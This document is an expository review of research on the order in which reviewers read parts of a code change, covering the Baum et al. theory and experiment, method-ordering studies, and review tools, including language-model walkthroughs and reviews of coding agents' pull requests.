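The order (t, x, y, z, m) is reversed, so every rating is 0. It still ranks above (m, x, y, z, t), which begins with the method but separates x from its test. Probably few reviewers would agree that keeping one test next to its method is worth reading the whole change backwards. Survey respondents preferred closeness to direction in a change with three parts and one relation, but they did not judge a trade-off like this one.

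The tours (m, x, y, z, t) and (m, y, x, t, z) are incomparable, since each has matches that the other lacks. In practice, choosing between them means deciding whether a test should come after all the callers or right after the one it tests. The formula leaves many such choices open, and Baum and colleagues accepted this because they had too little evidence to settle them.

### Caller first or callee first?

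The method that makes a call is the caller, and the method it calls is the callee. Reading from callee to caller is bottom-up, and reading from caller to callee is top-down. The survey asked about one callee with four callers. Respondents could rate several orders equally, so the columns add up to more than 130:

| Order | Rated among the best | Rated among the worst |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom-up | 111 | 16 |
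| Top-down, breadth-first | 35 | 61 |
| Top-down, depth-first | 34 | 67 |
| No sensible rule | 10 | 112 |

A breadth-first order finishes one level of calls before going on to the next, while a depth-first order follows each call down before returning.

The survey results strongly favour reading bottom-up, but many of the interviewees went top-down. The code used may explain the disagreement. In the survey, a reviewer who goes bottom-up learns one method and can then check four calls to it, while one who starts with the callers reads four calls to a method they don't yet know. If one method called four others, going bottom-up would mean reading four fragments before learning what they are for. Most of the interviewees also sorted the same change, which may partly explain their preference.

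Reading either the caller or the callee can also help a reviewer understand the other. The callee shows what a call does and what inputs it expects, while the caller shows why the callee exists. Baum and colleagues conclude that there is probably no simple rule for all cases. They cite a study by Yorai Geffen and Shahar Maoz which found that methods in open-source Java programs often come after the methods that call them, and they treat this as evidence for top-down order. Programmers who arrange their code this way presumably find it readable, though they may just be following a convention.

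Later evidence doesn't settle whether top-down or bottom-up order is better, either. Rahman and colleagues summarised the answers of developers who wanted files sorted by dependency as an order from interfaces to implementations to tests, which is mostly top-down. Dunsmore's systematic readers went bottom-up, yet they missed a call with swapped arguments more often than his unguided readers did. For this kind of defect, having the call next to the method definition may matter more than which comes first.

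### Understanding first or the riskiest parts first?

Some interviewees began their tours with something easy or with a natural entry point, such as the user interface, because this helped them understand what followed. Others began with the most important parts, with new code or with anything that didn't seem to fit in, which gets them to likely defects early. They also disagreed about when to read tests. A test shows how the new code is used, so it can serve as an introduction or as a summary at the end.

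Reviewers tend to check later files less well, which is the argument for starting with the risky parts. Researchers have proposed several ways to identify these parts. Bagirov and colleagues sorted files by the size of the edit. Bouraffa and colleagues list orders that begin with the code most likely to contain serious defects, or with the salient class, which is the class whose modification made the other edits necessary. Starting with the salient class could put important code first and also help explain the rest. In *Does Order Matter?*, Rahman and colleagues call for tools that consider both dependencies and risk.

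Baum and colleagues left importance out of their formula. They would remove clearly unimportant parts from the review and order the rest so that it is easy to understand. Their survey can't show whether reviewers agree, because the question about the coloured methods asked respondents to assume that they were all equally important.

The two aims conflict less than they appear to. The formula ranks tours by which parts are together, and often doesn't determine which group should come first. In the change with the unrelated correction u, the tours (u, m, x, y, z) and (m, x, y, z, u) are equally good, so a tool could put the riskier piece first without separating related parts. Starting with a risky caller goes against the preferred direction, but the theory treats direction as less important than grouping. The aims conflict mainly when a tool sorts every file separately by risk or size, because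 a long definition could then come first and a one-line call to it last.

In a roughly comparable experiment with hypertext, Salmerón and colleagues had people read a text of about 4,000 words on atmospheric pollution, divided into 27 sections readable in any order. Some readers chose the section most closely related to the one they had just read, while others chose the most interesting one and put off the rest. Readers who knew little about the subject learned more by following related sections. For those with some knowledge, both strategies worked equally well. If this applies to code review, reading related parts in sequence matters most for newcomers to a program, and reviewers who know it can start with the part that looks riskiest. But learning about pollution is a different task from finding defects, and an interesting section is not the same as a risky file.

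### Can an order be too helpful?

All six principles assume that reviewers do better when reading is easier. Baum and colleagues mention evidence against this from research on school texts. In *Are Good Texts Always Better* (McNamara et al., 1996), students read versions of a science text that differed in coherence, or how clearly a text connects its ideas. Salmerón and colleagues summarise this line of research as showing that readers who know little about a subject understand it better from a coherent text, while knowledgeable readers can gain a deeper understanding from a less coherent one. The usual explanation is that gaps in the text force knowledgeable readers to make connections themselves, which readers with little knowledge can't do.

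Experienced reviewers might respond in the same way. They could accept each part of a well-ordered change with little scrutiny because it confirms the one before. If the order were bad, they would have to work out how the parts fit together, and might notice a mismatch while doing so. Baum and colleagues think it is worth investigating whether a good tour makes reviewers passive and so less effective.

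This effect may not be large. In *Revisiting the Reverse Cohesion Effect*, McCarthy, Steinberg and colleagues (2020) gave 511 high school students texts on ecosystems or on women's suffrage. They made the texts more or less cohesive by adding or removing connecting words and repeated terms. On the ecosystems test, students scored 46.1% with the more cohesive version and 45.3% with the less cohesive one. On the suffrage test, the scores were 33.9% and 34.4%. The students' knowledge made no significant difference to the effect of cohesion in either test. McNamara was one of the researchers, so the result did not come from a rival group, though they suggest that their edits may have missed the passages that mattered for the questions. In an earlier experiment with 143 college students, knowledgeable students who were weak readers benefited from a less cohesive text, but those who read well did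 better with the more cohesive version.

These experiments also changed the wording of a text, whereas a review tool changes only the order of the code. Salmerón and colleagues did study order, and they believe that choosing the next section made readers with some knowledge think actively, whichever strategy they used. A tool that sets the reading order takes that choice away. It would most help newcomers, who have trouble finding the connections by themselves, but reviewers who know the program could lose something useful.

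### What the theory leaves out

Every relation in the graph counts equally, although the survey answers suggest that reviewers care more about some than others. Two methods that share a few words can produce the same kind of match as a method and its only caller. Baum and colleagues had too little evidence to include degrees of similarity or to decide which patterns should take priority. They also paid little attention to deletions. Deleting a line can remove a check that a distant call relied on, and if that call wasn't edited, it isn't part of the change and no tour will include it.

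A tour visits every change part exactly once, but the reviewers in the same study's logs moved around much more. A 2004 study of design diagrams by Bruce Hungerford and colleagues, which Baum and colleagues cite, suggests that such movement can be useful. The most effective reviewers seemed to be those who switched frequently between related parts of different diagrams. For the jEdit column change, the best path might be to read the call, then the definition, then the call again. The formula can't express this path because the path visits the call twice.

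Reviewers also differ, and the theory allows each one their own set of patterns. Someone who prefers top-down reading, for example, could use a pattern that rates callers first. But the theory doesn't explain how to find out which patterns suit a person, or whether the patterns should change as that person learns the program. Bouraffa and colleagues found that no single order accounted for how people comment on GitHub. They recommend letting reviewers rearrange the list and giving them information such as the size of each edit and a summary of each file.

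Baum and colleagues also suggest replacing the fixed tour with a tool that can recommend, at any point in the review, what to read next based on what the reviewer has already read. It could suggest going back to a definition the reviewer saw twenty minutes ago, or opening an unchanged file that a new call depends on.

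## Do reviewers find more defects when the order is better?

The six principles came from developers' stated preferences, not from the number of defects they found. Baum and colleagues first tested them in the experiment that also measured working memory. Most participants reviewed one of the two large jEdit changes in one of the theory's best orders and the other in one of its worst. The researchers compared efficiency, the only measure for which the theory predicts a gain.

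### Best and worst orders

To construct the orders, the researchers listed the relations between the parts of each change and assumed a ranking with similarity at the top. A program then computed a best order, one that no other order beats under the theory. The researchers made a worst order by rearranging the parts by hand and used the program to check it.

They made two such pairs for each change. One pair keeps the parts of each file together, as common review tools do, while the other can separate them. Every participant saw two of these four kinds of order. The table lists the figure for the theoretically better order first.

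| Comparison | People | Median defects per hour | Mean defects per hour | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best and worst, files whole | 18 | 8.7 and 5.5 | 9.1 and 6.3 | 0.11 |
| Best and worst, files broken up | 18 | 9.4 and 7.0 | 9.4 and 9.8 | 1.00 |
| Worst with files whole, worst with files broken up | 14 | 11.9 and 12.1 | 11.4 and 11.8 | 0.67 |

The p-values come from the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences between each person's two reviews by size and checks whether the larger differences mostly have the same sign.

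When files were kept whole, the median was 59% higher in the best order than in the worst. If order made no difference, about 11% of such experiments would produce a difference at least this large (p ≈ 0.11). With three comparisons, the Bonferroni–Holm correction requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.05/3 = 0.017, so this difference is not close to significant.

With files broken up, the median was higher for the best order, but the mean was higher for the worst. This can happen when a few people do extremely well with one order, because they raise the mean but hardly affect the median. Baum and colleagues call the means a possible contradiction of their theory. Perhaps reviewers get disoriented when one file's parts appear in several places, even if each part is next to something related. But breaking up files made practically no difference between the two worst orders, which counts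 against this explanation.

Differences between people were larger than any difference between orders. With the worst order that kept files whole, the group that also saw the best order found a median of 5.5 defects per hour, while the group that also saw the worst order with files broken up found 11.9. Both groups reviewed the same two changes, so only figures within the same row of the table can be safely compared.

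Participants did seem to notice the order. When asked which large change was more complicated, 26 named the one they had seen in the worse order, 13 named the other and 11 saw no difference. A split at least as uneven as 26 to 13 would occur by chance about 5% of the time. One participant described the change in the worse order as "pure code chaos". But when asked which change they had understood better, 22 named the one in the better order and 18 the one in the worse order, which is close to the even split expected by chance.

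### Did people with less working memory gain more?

If a better order helps by reducing what a reviewer has to remember, people with less working memory should gain the most. In the comparison that kept files whole, 11 of the 18 people had span scores below the median. Their median efficiency was 10.1 defects per hour with the best order and 5.3 with the worst (p = 0.054). The published means imply that the other seven averaged about 7.4 with the best order and 7.1 with the worst, so nearly all of the gain came from the lower scorers.

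The theory predicts this result, but the evidence is weak. It comes from only eleven people, and the p-value is above the usual significance threshold even before correcting for the several subgroups examined. Baum and colleagues also did not test whether low scorers gained more than the others.

In the comparison with files broken up, however, the six low scorers averaged more defects per hour with the worst order (11.0) than with the best (8.7), although their median was higher with the best order (8.6 against 7.2). The other twelve people averaged about 9.8 with the best order and 9.2 with the worst. If the best order helped with whole files because it saved memory, it should have helped low scorers here too. Both patterns could easily be chance in groups this small.

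### Too few participants

Before the experiment, Baum and colleagues simulated it on a computer to estimate its statistical power, the probability of detecting a real effect. They concluded that they needed at least 60 participants, assuming they could analyse everyone together, but only 50 finished. The data also violated some assumptions of the planned analysis, and drop-outs had left the groups unbalanced, so they analysed the three groups separately.

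When files were kept whole, the estimated gain was 2.7 defects per hour (95% confidence interval −0.7 to 5.5), after allowing for differences between the changes and between first and second reviews in a statistical model. A rough calculation based on the width of that interval suggests that the gain would have to be about 4.4 defects per hour, or 70% of the average with the worst order, for a group of 18 to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Detecting a gain of 2.7 equally reliably would take nearly 50 people in this comparison alone.

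Participants dropping out can also bias a result. *Considerations and Pitfalls in Controlled Experiments on Code Comprehension* (2021) warns that if unsuccessful participants become discouraged and leave, only the more successful ones reach the last questions. If a confusing order makes weaker reviewers quit, the results from those who remain will make that order look better than it is.

People seem to have given up about equally often with good and bad orders. Baum and colleagues note that 23 of the 37 people who gave up during a large review (62%) were looking at one of the worst orders. The 50 people who finished completed 100 large reviews, and 64 of those also used a worst order, since 14 people saw only worst orders and the other 36 saw one each. The drop-out figure therefore may not be evidence that bad orders put people off.

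### What the comparison left out

Baum and colleagues report that effectiveness tended to be as good or better with the better orders, but they did not test this formally. A reviewer can also become more efficient without finding more defects. In their experiment, participants found fewer defects in their second large review than in their first, but they worked so much faster that their efficiency rose from about 7.4 to 8.6 defects per hour.

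They also counted all defects, but the theory is mainly about connections between parts. A misspelled message is equally easy to spot wherever it comes in the order. The clearest test would count only delocalized defects, but the two large changes contained only five, of which participants found 1.3 on average. Comparing orders on so few found defects would have been even less reliable.

The experiment also didn't include alphabetical order, which most teams would be replacing. The worst orders were deliberately bad. One participant complained that the edits to a file were shown out of their order in the file, which doesn't happen in an ordinary list of files. Alphabetical order probably lies between the extremes, so a team that replaced it would gain less than the difference between the best and worst orders.

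### One order in 330,343 pull requests

*Does Order Matter?* (2026) studied only GitHub's default alphabetical order, so it does not compare different orders. Rahman and colleagues treated a bug fix in the next change to a file as a sign of a hidden bug. By this measure, the file had a hidden bug in 57% of the 756,814 cases they analysed.

Two experienced developers checked a sample of 384 commits and agreed with the automatic labels in 97% and 99% of cases. The method is therefore good at recognising descriptions of bug fixes. The check doesn't show that the bugs were already there during the earlier review, or that a reviewer could have seen them.

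Files with a hidden bug were at position 8.95 on average, and the others at 8.58. The study's test statistics imply that a random file with a hidden bug is further down its list than a random file without one about 51% of the time, compared with 50% if position were unrelated to bugs. This small difference is statistically significant (p < 0.001) because the study included so many files.

Rahman and colleagues argue that a small effect matters when a default setting repeats it in thousands of reviews. This would be a good reason to change the order if another order removed the harm, but some file always comes last. A new order can help overall only if it puts files that need less attention at the end or brings related files together, and data from a single order can't show whether either works. Rahman and colleagues acknowledge that they found an association, not a cause, and suggest that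 future studies compare alphabetical order with orders based on dependencies or risk.

Their data also record each file's position in the list rather than when reviewers read it, and many reviewers don't follow the list. The study measured position, whereas the theory of Baum and colleagues is about the distance between related parts. Two related files at positions 20 and 21 are late in the list but ideally placed for comparison because they are next to each other.

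The 2019 experiment had known defects and controlled orders, but too few people. The 2026 study has so much data that chance hardly matters, but more data can't make up for uncertain defects or the lack of a second order to compare. The tiny association it found is therefore not evidence that a better order would have only a tiny effect.

### The order of methods in a class

The order of the methods in a Java class doesn't affect what the program does, so programmers can arrange them to suit readers. In *On method ordering*, Geffen and Maoz (2016) automated four ordering strategies and tested how well engineers understood the reordered code. One strategy places every method above those it calls, and another puts methods that call each other side by side. These two strategies correspond roughly to direction and closeness in the theory of Baum and colleagues.

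Naim (2024) reports in *Beyond Syntax* that the strategies made little or no difference to whether people answered questions about the code correctly, but that some reduced the time they took. Baum and colleagues write that people, especially those with less experience, tended to understand code more efficiently when methods that call each other were together, but that the results were not statistically significant. Naim, however, writes that Geffen and Maoz mention no statistical tests, so the time saving is uncertain on either account.

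Naim's own study, a bachelor's thesis at Saarland University, was a small follow-up with an eye tracker. Twelve participants, eleven of them students, read four Java classes of seven methods each and answered three questions about each class. Everyone saw four different orders, one per class:

| Order of methods | Correct answers (of 36) | Mean reading time |
|---|---|---|
| Callers above the methods they call | 21 | 182 s |
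| Mainly by which other code may use the method | 20 | 141 s |
| By shared data or similar purpose | 23 | 138 s |
| Random | 23 | 160 s |

Correctness, time and eye movements did not differ significantly between the orders, including the random one. When Naim asked participants to choose between three arrangements of another class, they preferred the one with callers first, although that order had the longest reading times in the main task. This is another reason not to treat developers' preferences as proof that an order works.

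Twelve people are too few to rule out a useful effect, and order was unlikely to matter much in this task. Each class fitted on one screen, so readers could glance from a call to the method it used, wherever that method was, and had little to remember. A review of 490 lines in seven files would not fit on one screen, so readers would probably have to remember more.

### Tests first, or one file first

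Another simple rule is to read the tests before the production code. *Test Code Review in the Era of GitHub Actions* (2026) cites a controlled experiment by Spadini and colleagues in which this did not significantly affect the overall number or quality of review comments. Bacchelli described a result in which reviewers found more of the defects in a test file when they saw it first. The two results are compatible because reviewers can pay more attention to one file without changing the total number of comments.

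In the experiment with the discount and shipping files in *First Come First Served*, reviewers who saw the discount file first and the shipping file last found 58 of 112 possible defects (52%), and those who saw the reverse order found 44 of 100 (44%). This difference could easily be due to chance. The order clearly affected whether reviewers found the wrong discount, but there is no good evidence that it affected how many defects they found in total. Since the files had few connections, the experiment also can't show whether putting related code together helps.

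### How large could the effect be?

Only the 2019 experiment measured how many defects reviewers found with orders designed to bring related parts together. Reviewers found about 0.8 more defects per hour (9%) with the best order than with the worst, averaged over the experiment's two comparisons with more weight given to the more precise one. The 95% interval runs from 14% fewer defects per hour to 32% more. The estimate is rough because the data did not meet all the assumptions of the model used to calculate it.

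Chance could also explain why a better order led to a gain when files were kept whole but not when they were broken up. The two estimates differ by about three defects per hour, but both are very uncertain, so it is too early to conclude that a good order works only when files stay whole.

These figures make a very large general benefit unlikely, but they are consistent with either a small benefit or none. An experiment of the same kind would need around 400 people to detect a gain of 10% reliably. The other studies don't narrow the range, because they tested something else or had too few participants. There is therefore too little evidence to settle the question. Baum and colleagues write in their summary that there "seems to be an effect" of order, but their data fit better with their abstract, where they write that they can't reliably conclude whether there is one.

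They nevertheless recommend more work on tools that sort changes automatically. A team could try such a tool with little effort, whereas every reviewer has to learn a reading technique. This is a reasonable argument for experimenting with the order, but it doesn't show that the benefit would be large.

### Scrolling and searching

Reviewers who can move around freely need not follow the order a tool chooses. According to the logs of the 2019 experiment, some participants relied heavily on the browser's search function, while others scrolled more or less from top to bottom. Someone who searches for a method's name can reach its definition in seconds, however far away it is.

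Baum and colleagues let participants depart from the given order because a more restrictive tool would have been less like the ones developers use. This weakened the comparison, since participants could partly repair a bad order or abandon a good one. Showing one part at a time would reveal more clearly whether order affects understanding. But reviewers will still scroll and search after a team changes the order in its review tool, so the weaker effect, measured with that freedom, is the one that matters in practice.

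Order may matter more to beginners. Naim summarises an eye-tracking study by Busjahn and colleagues in which novices read code almost like ordinary text, while experts seemed to follow the path the program takes when it runs. An expert who jumps from call to call largely chooses their own reading order. This would explain why the less experienced participants in Geffen and Maoz's study seemed to benefit most from having related methods together.

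### Does a good order make reviewers passive?

Many reading techniques try to make the reviewer work actively instead of reducing the load. If a good order made reviewers passive, they might understand the change less well. Participants in the 2019 experiment answered questions about each change after reviewing it. When files were kept whole, they got 67% right with the best order and 57% with the worst. When files were broken up, they got 61% right with the best order and 65% with the worst. Neither difference was significant, so there is no consistent sign of harm.

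However, reviewers can understand a change and still miss defects in it. Dunsmore's systematic readers seldom reread the code and often missed a call with swapped arguments, though this may have been because writing specifications left them less time to look around.

A tool that only rearranges the parts would still let reviewers go back, but they may see less reason to. Baum and colleagues published their navigation logs, so other researchers could check whether participants returned to earlier parts less often when the order was good. If the participants who went back less still noticed the swapped arguments, the order saved them effort, but if they missed more of them, it probably made them less careful.

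## Can review tools do some of the remembering?

A better reading order can shorten how long a reviewer has to remember something, and a review tool can remove the need to remember it by keeping it on the screen. A person with pencil and paper can multiply two six-digit numbers, which few people can do in their heads, because the paper holds the intermediate results. Psychologists who study distributed cognition treat the person and the paper as one system, and a reviewer and a review tool can be viewed the same way.

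Gullstrand Heander recounts in *Towards Modeling and Improving Human-Centered Code Review* (2025) that in 1962 the computing pioneer Douglas Engelbart imagined an architect whose computer draws the plans and measures the distances. Engelbart advised tool designers to start by asking what is hard about a task. With a delocalized defect, the reviewer has to find the related code, remember its details and compare them with the code at hand. The most popular review tools offer little help with this. They still centre on the two-way diff, which the first dedicated review tool, ICICLE, already had in 1990.

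Baum and Schneider (2016), in *On the Need for a New Generation of Code Review Tools*, called for "cognitive support review tools". They drew on earlier research and on interviews with 24 professionals, who often complained about large changes. Teams can split unrelated edits into separate changes, but Baum and Schneider argue that a change has a "smallest natural size", so some large ones will remain. A guiding tool does some of the reviewers' work for them, whereas a reading technique such as Dunsmore's requires them to work differently. Guiding tools are less flexible than a plain diff, which works for any text file. To link calls to definitions, for example, a tool has to analyse each programming language it supports.

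Most kinds of support also give the reviewer something new to read:

| Support | What the reviewer no longer has to remember | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Links between calls and definitions | Where the related code is | Lists of links, most of which lead to no defect |
| Related code side by side | What the related code contains | A second piece of code on the screen |
| Grouping and ordering | Which parts belong together | Group titles and explanations |
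| Summaries | What an earlier part does | The summary, and the code again if the reviewer checks it |
| "Viewed" marks | Which files they have finished | Almost nothing |

### Linking calls and definitions

Programming environments have long let developers jump from a call to its definition. One of Baum and Schneider's interviewees thought reviewing purely in Crucible, a review tool without such features, works only for trivial changes. Jumping saves the reviewer a search, but if the definition replaces the call on the screen, they still have to remember the call.

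Gasparini (2019), in *Visualisation of Code Changes for Code Review*, tried to avoid this with ChangeViz, a tool that shows an ordinary diff between two sidebars. The left sidebar lists every place in the program that calls a method defined in the diff. The right one gives the location and signature (the name and inputs) of each method that the diff calls. In the jEdit column change, a reviewer who saw the signature `columnMoved(int from, int to)` next to the faulty call could spot the swap without leaving the line. If the signature gave only the types of the inputs, `columnMoved(int, int)`, the reviewer would have to open the definition to see it.

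Gasparini chose this design after showing 15 developers three prototypes. Two of the prototypes presented the structure of a change in pictures. The developers found these interesting but too complex, and they wanted the code to remain the centre of attention.

To evaluate ChangeViz, Gasparini planted one defect in each of two changes to JabRef, a reference manager. Half the participants reviewed both changes on GitHub and half in ChangeViz. Everyone found the first defect, which was visible within the change. They took an average of 5 minutes 36 seconds on GitHub and 4 minutes 42 seconds in ChangeViz, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39).

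The second defect was an edit to the `build` method that had unwanted effects on code that called it. Those callers were outside the change, so reordering the diff could not have shown them. Within the 25 minutes allowed, none of the six GitHub users and two of the six ChangeViz users found the defect. (The thesis mentions ten participants, but its results for this task add up to twelve.) If the tools were equally good, a difference at least this large would occur in about 45% of such experiments.

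Most of the other four ChangeViz users hardly used the left sidebar, which listed the affected callers, even after a hint to think about the side effects of that file's changes. When Gasparini explained the defect afterwards, they said it was reasonably easy to spot with the tool. Gasparini suspects that the amount of information overwhelmed them after only five minutes of practice. Both people who succeeded were professionals with more than five years of Java experience. A list of callers saves a reviewer from searching for them, but the reviewer still has to realise that they are worth checking.

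The comparison also favoured ChangeViz because GitHub could not search the code as it stood after the change. Some GitHub users tried to search it for the callers, which they could have done easily with the change open in a programming environment.

*GazePrinter* (2026) mentions a more favourable result from Cheng and colleagues, who built a prototype that draws connections between the code under review and related code, and reported that it made programmers' reviews more efficient.

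### Missing and wrong links

Reviewers who get used to links may stop looking for connections the tool hasn't linked. Links could also be wrong. In the jEdit change, the faulty call to `columnMoved` is inside another method of the same name, so a tool that matched only names might link the call to the method around it. Static analysis, which examines code without running it, can tell the two methods apart by their inputs, since one takes an event and the other takes two whole numbers.

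But ChangeViz, which uses static analysis, has gaps too. It can't show definitions from external libraries, so it would have been little help with Dunsmore's `purge` defect, where students needed to know what the library method `after` expects. It also analyses only the new version of the code, so it can't link to a call that the change deleted, even if other code relied on that call.

Links between calls can also miss connections through data. In Letovsky and Soloway's database program, such a link would show that the main routine calls `RESTORE`, but not that the main routine later reads the change counter to decide whether to save the file. To show that, a tool would have to connect every line that changes a variable with every line that reads it. This would expose more scattered plans but also produce longer lists, which reviewers may ignore. Gasparini faced a similar choice and dropped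 a feature for exploring chains of calls, because earlier research suggested that following several links at once is too demanding.

### Comparing code side by side

An ordinary diff already spares reviewers from remembering the old version of a line while they read the new one, but not when the two versions are in different places. If a developer moves a method to another file, the diff shows a deletion in one file and an addition in the other. The reviewer then has to work out whether the method's code also changed.

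Gullstrand Heander and colleagues worked with developers to design a more flexible way to compare code blocks in Gerrit. The design is intended for refactored code, meaning code that someone has restructured without meaning to change what it does. They checked it with an interactive mock-up, which can show whether developers like the idea but not whether they would find more defects.

Software can sometimes make the comparison itself. *Support Systems for Modern Code Reviews (II)*, a briefing on 20 studies, describes RefDistiller, which looks for missing edits in refactored code and for edits that change its behaviour. This is feasible because refactored code should behave as it did before. A new feature has no earlier behaviour to compare with. A program might still flag the swapped column positions because `getToIndex` appears where an input called `from` belongs, but it could not have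 detected this mismatch if the developer had named the inputs `a` and `b`.

### Following the reviewer's eyes

A tool could show fewer links if it had some indication of what the reviewer was working on. Saranpää, Apell Skjutar and colleagues (2023) used an eye tracker for this in *GANDER*, a platform for code review experiments. They added an assistant that highlights related names in the code depending on where the reviewer looks.

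The seven participants found the assistant overwhelming and missed having explicit actions to control it. This is understandable, since reviewers look at many names without wanting help with them. The study was a proof of concept, so it shows that the platform can respond to gaze in real time, but it does not show that highlighting helps people find defects.

Later tools track a developer's gaze but send nothing to an AI assistant until the developer asks. *GAZEAIDE* (2026) describes GazeCopilot, which turns gaze measurements into text for an assistant only when the developer presses a keyboard shortcut. GAZEAIDE itself records what the developer has looked at and can include this record in questions to an assistant. A review tool could use such a record to recommend what to reread, but the record wouldn't show whether the reviewer had understood a definition or only looked at it.

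### Ordering a change automatically

A change with 15 parts, like large change A in the jEdit experiment, has about 1.3 trillion possible tours, too many for a tool to compare one by one while the reviewer waits. Baum therefore developed an efficient algorithm for finding an optimal order. The algorithm was presented in a doctoral thesis together with CoRT, a review tool for research and everyday use that guides reviewers through the parts of a change. Developers at a partner company used CoRT in their regular work. The inconclusive 2019 experiment is still the only controlled test of the underlying theory.

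Baum and colleagues also studied whether a tool could leave unimportant parts of a change out of the review. They used a medium-sized company's records of past reviews to predict which parts would lead to a remark. By skipping the rest, reviewers could have avoided 25% of the parts while missing only about 1% of the remarks. Much of this reduction came from simple rules about the form of the code. Some developers at the company opposed leaving parts out.

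This approach has a further risk for delocalized defects. A reviewer who notices a pair of swapped arguments will probably comment on the call, not on the definition. A tool that learned from such comments might treat the definition as unimportant and hide it, even though reviewers need it to see the mistake. Baum and Schneider recognise the underlying problem when they distinguish code that needs detailed checking from code that reviewers need only to understand the rest.

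In *Automatic Ordering of Code Changes for Review*, Fregnan (2018) also turned the theory into a tool, which sorts the edits in a commit by their relations. Fregnan then investigated whether developers considered this order useful and what influenced their opinion, but this doesn't test how many defects they find.

*CG-Diff* (2026) organises a change around its call graph, a map of which method calls which. Seven developers, four of them academic researchers, each reviewed one pull request in CG-Diff and another on GitHub. Their task was to make sense of the code rather than to find as many issues as possible. The experimenters chose pull requests with few references to code outside the change, which made the two tasks easier to compare but left out situations like the one in JabRef, where the important callers were elsewhere.

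### Walkthroughs written by language models

Static analysis works best within a single programming language. Codestory's *Logical Grouping*, the documentation for a tool that organises commits, lists connections that static analysis can't easily find, such as those between a feature and its description in a text file, or between a web page and a server written in different languages. A language model can often infer such connections from the wording and apparent purpose of the edits.

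Several companies have built this into review tools. In October 2025, GitHub's *Grouping changes in a pull request with Copilot in public preview* announced a feature that sorts edits into groups such as refactorings, configuration updates and test improvements. Cognition, the maker of the coding agent Devin, launched Devin Review on 21 January 2026, according to TestingCatalog's *Devin launches AI-powered code review tool for GitHub projects*. Cognition's *Devin Review* describes how the tool groups connected edits, puts them in order and explains each one. Reviewers can also switch to an ordinary list of files.

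In May 2026, CodeRabbit introduced a more elaborate version. As Kukreja explains in *Introducing Change Stack* (2026), it divides a change into independent groups and each group into layers. Each layer covers particular lines of the diff and has its own summary, sometimes with a diagram. As the reviewer scrolls, the tool highlights the summary of the code in view. CodeRabbit's *Explainable PRs and smarter reviewer routing* gives a typical order: the structure of the data, the server code that uses it, the responses the server sends, the web pages that read them, and finally the tests. This is close to the bottom-up order that most respondents preferred in the survey by Baum and colleagues.

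CodeRabbit describes the process as reverse engineering how the author built the change. The author could provide this information instead, and some of the reviewers surveyed by Rahman and colleagues wanted the author to set the order of the files and explain it in the description. The author knows why each edit is there, which a model can only infer. But writing a good guide takes effort, and an author who has misunderstood a connection will probably leave it out.

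The tools' makers promise large benefits. GitHub tells users that they can review complex changes faster and with more confidence, and Kukreja writes that a diagram can cut the time it takes to understand what a change is about from 20 minutes to 30 seconds. Neither announcement gives measurements. No independent study appears to have tested whether reviewers find more defects with a walkthrough written by a model.

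Grouping could also do harm by separating related files. Alphabetical order puts the two jEdit files next to each other because their names begin with the same words. If a model assigned the call to a user interface group and the definition to a data group, it would move them further apart. In changes with more than 50 files, the tool described in cubic's *Intelligent diff ordering* shows only one group at a time, so the call and the definition would not appear on the same page. Reviewers may also assume that a group with a sensible title contains everything relevant, whereas someone reading a list of files knows that they have to look for connections themselves.

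### Keeping track of what has been read

Marking files as viewed is the simplest way to relieve a reviewer's memory, and the new tools still allow it. In cubic, a reviewer can also mark a whole group at once, and the tool then moves on to the next. Rahman and colleagues suggest adding indicators that show how much attention each file has received.

Code can also change during review. Change Stack warns reviewers when an explanation is based on an outdated version, and Devin's documentation describes a notice showing the last commit analysed and the number of new commits. Without such a warning, a reviewer could rely on an explanation of code that has since changed.

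All these marks apply to files or groups. A reviewer can truthfully mark both jEdit files as viewed without comparing the call with the definition. A tool could instead list the connections in a change and let the reviewer tick off each comparison. That would record the comparisons needed to find delocalized defects, though a long list of routine calls would soon tempt reviewers to tick without looking.

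### When the summary replaces the code

A reviewer who has a summary of a method doesn't have to remember how the method works or read it again. Ready-made specifications seemed to help reviewers in Abdelnabi's experiment in Rome. Whether a model's summary has the same effect depends partly on what the model bases it on.

Suppose a model summarises the column change as "when the user moves a column, the program moves the matching entry in its list". This describes what the author intended and probably matches the pull request's description, but it isn't what the code does. A summary based strictly on the code would be more useful because it would show that the two positions are reversed, though the reviewer would still have to notice that this is wrong.

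A fluent summary can make a wrong guess seem more plausible, and plausibility is one of the conditions under which Letovsky and Soloway expected people not to check. A summary can also make checking easier if it links directly to the relevant lines, as the summaries in Change Stack do. But to check a statement about two distant parts of the code, the reviewer needs links to both.

Careful checking takes time. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes a randomised trial, run in 2024, of a system that wrote patches in response to reviewers' comments. Reviews took longer when reviewers saw the patches, apparently because they felt responsible for checking them as well as the author's code. When the system's developers collapsed the patches so that reviewers saw them only on request, the slowdown disappeared. Reviewers may feel less need to check a summary, because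 it doesn't go into the program. That would save time but let more errors in the summaries go unnoticed.

Showing summaries selectively would also limit the extra reading. cubic's *Diff group explanation* describes a tool that adds a summary and a diagram only when a group of edits is dense or spread over several files. Reviewers most need help with these groups, but summaries of them are also the hardest to check.

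People who check carefully at first may not continue to do so. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. From the first half of their reviews to the second, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the share of reviews that requested changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. The reviewers may have become less careful, or the agents' code may have improved. The study did not examine summaries, but a reviewer who has read fifty accurate summaries has the same reason to stop checking the next one.

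## Do changes written by coding agents exceed what a reviewer can hold in mind?

A coding agent can edit many files in minutes, and somebody then has to review the result. The argument that this overloads human memory holds only if agents write larger or more scattered changes than people do, those changes contain more delocalized defects, and reviewers miss these defects because their working memory is limited. If reviewers miss them because they lack time, background knowledge or the will to look, giving reviewers less to remember will not help much.

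### Are agents' changes larger or more scattered?

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* includes an analysis of more than 2.5 million pull requests, up to February 2026, from 2,860 GitHub projects. The researchers measured how people review agents' changes, but not how large or scattered the changes are. They note that earlier studies disagree on whether agents' pull requests are larger or smaller than people's.

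Pham and Ghaleb (2026), in *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment*, compared 31,268 pull requests by five coding agents with 6,135 by people, nearly all from the first seven months of 2025. The agents' pull requests had medians of three edited files, one folder and 90 lines, compared with four files, two folders and 88 lines for people's. OpenAI's Codex wrote about two-thirds of the agents' pull requests, so the agents' medians mainly describe one product. Agents also worked on documentation and tests more often than people did.

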